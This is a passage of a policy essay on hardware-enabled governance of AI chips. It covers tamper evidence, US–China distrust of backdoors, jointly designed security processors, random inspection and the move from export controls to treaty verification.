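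Security is also a real problem for hardware governance. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break the protection of an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a sale, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection needn't be perfect if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This approach resembles nuclear inspection, but it works only where a country lets inspectors examine its chips.

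China would struggle to confirm that American checks contain no backdoor, so it has reason to distrust them even if there is none. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during a chip's design and manufacture. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with a Huawei chip.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival countries could design the security hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Each device could also contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock if their outputs differed. As another check, inspectors could take apart finished devices at random. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspecting one in every thousand of all finished devices would give a 63%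 chance of finding at least one compromised device.

### From export controls to a treaty

CNAS expected export controls to be an early use of these mechanisms, with international agreements coming later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly sketches a path from good practice to legal requirements and then international governance. Using the mechanisms for export controls first could help prepare for international agreements. Companies would learn to run location checks and keep records of chips, and smugglers' attempts to cheat would expose weaknesses before a treaty depended on the equipment.

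But verifying a treaty would require different information. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. Export controls rely heavily on the first two. Under a treaty, China could openly own powerful chips, and inspectors would mainly need to know how it used them.

Export controls also add to the hidden stock of chips that inspectors would have to find under a treaty. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia servers has a strong reason to keep them off any official list, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get companies to declare them. The controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, and Washington can't require any function in chips made there.

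Chip records, outside sensors and openly published designs would be the easiest parts to reuse, because both the United States and China could examine them. A remote off-switch controlled by Washington would probably do harm by confirming the suspicion that American verification is a way to deny China technology. Aarne and Petrie think an international body might start with existing technology as a temporary standard, but they doubt that countries would accept an improvised or commercial design for long.

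Baker and colleagues also see a possible benefit for chipmakers. If inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, Washington could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to help develop the checks, as long as officials relaxed the bans once the checks worked.
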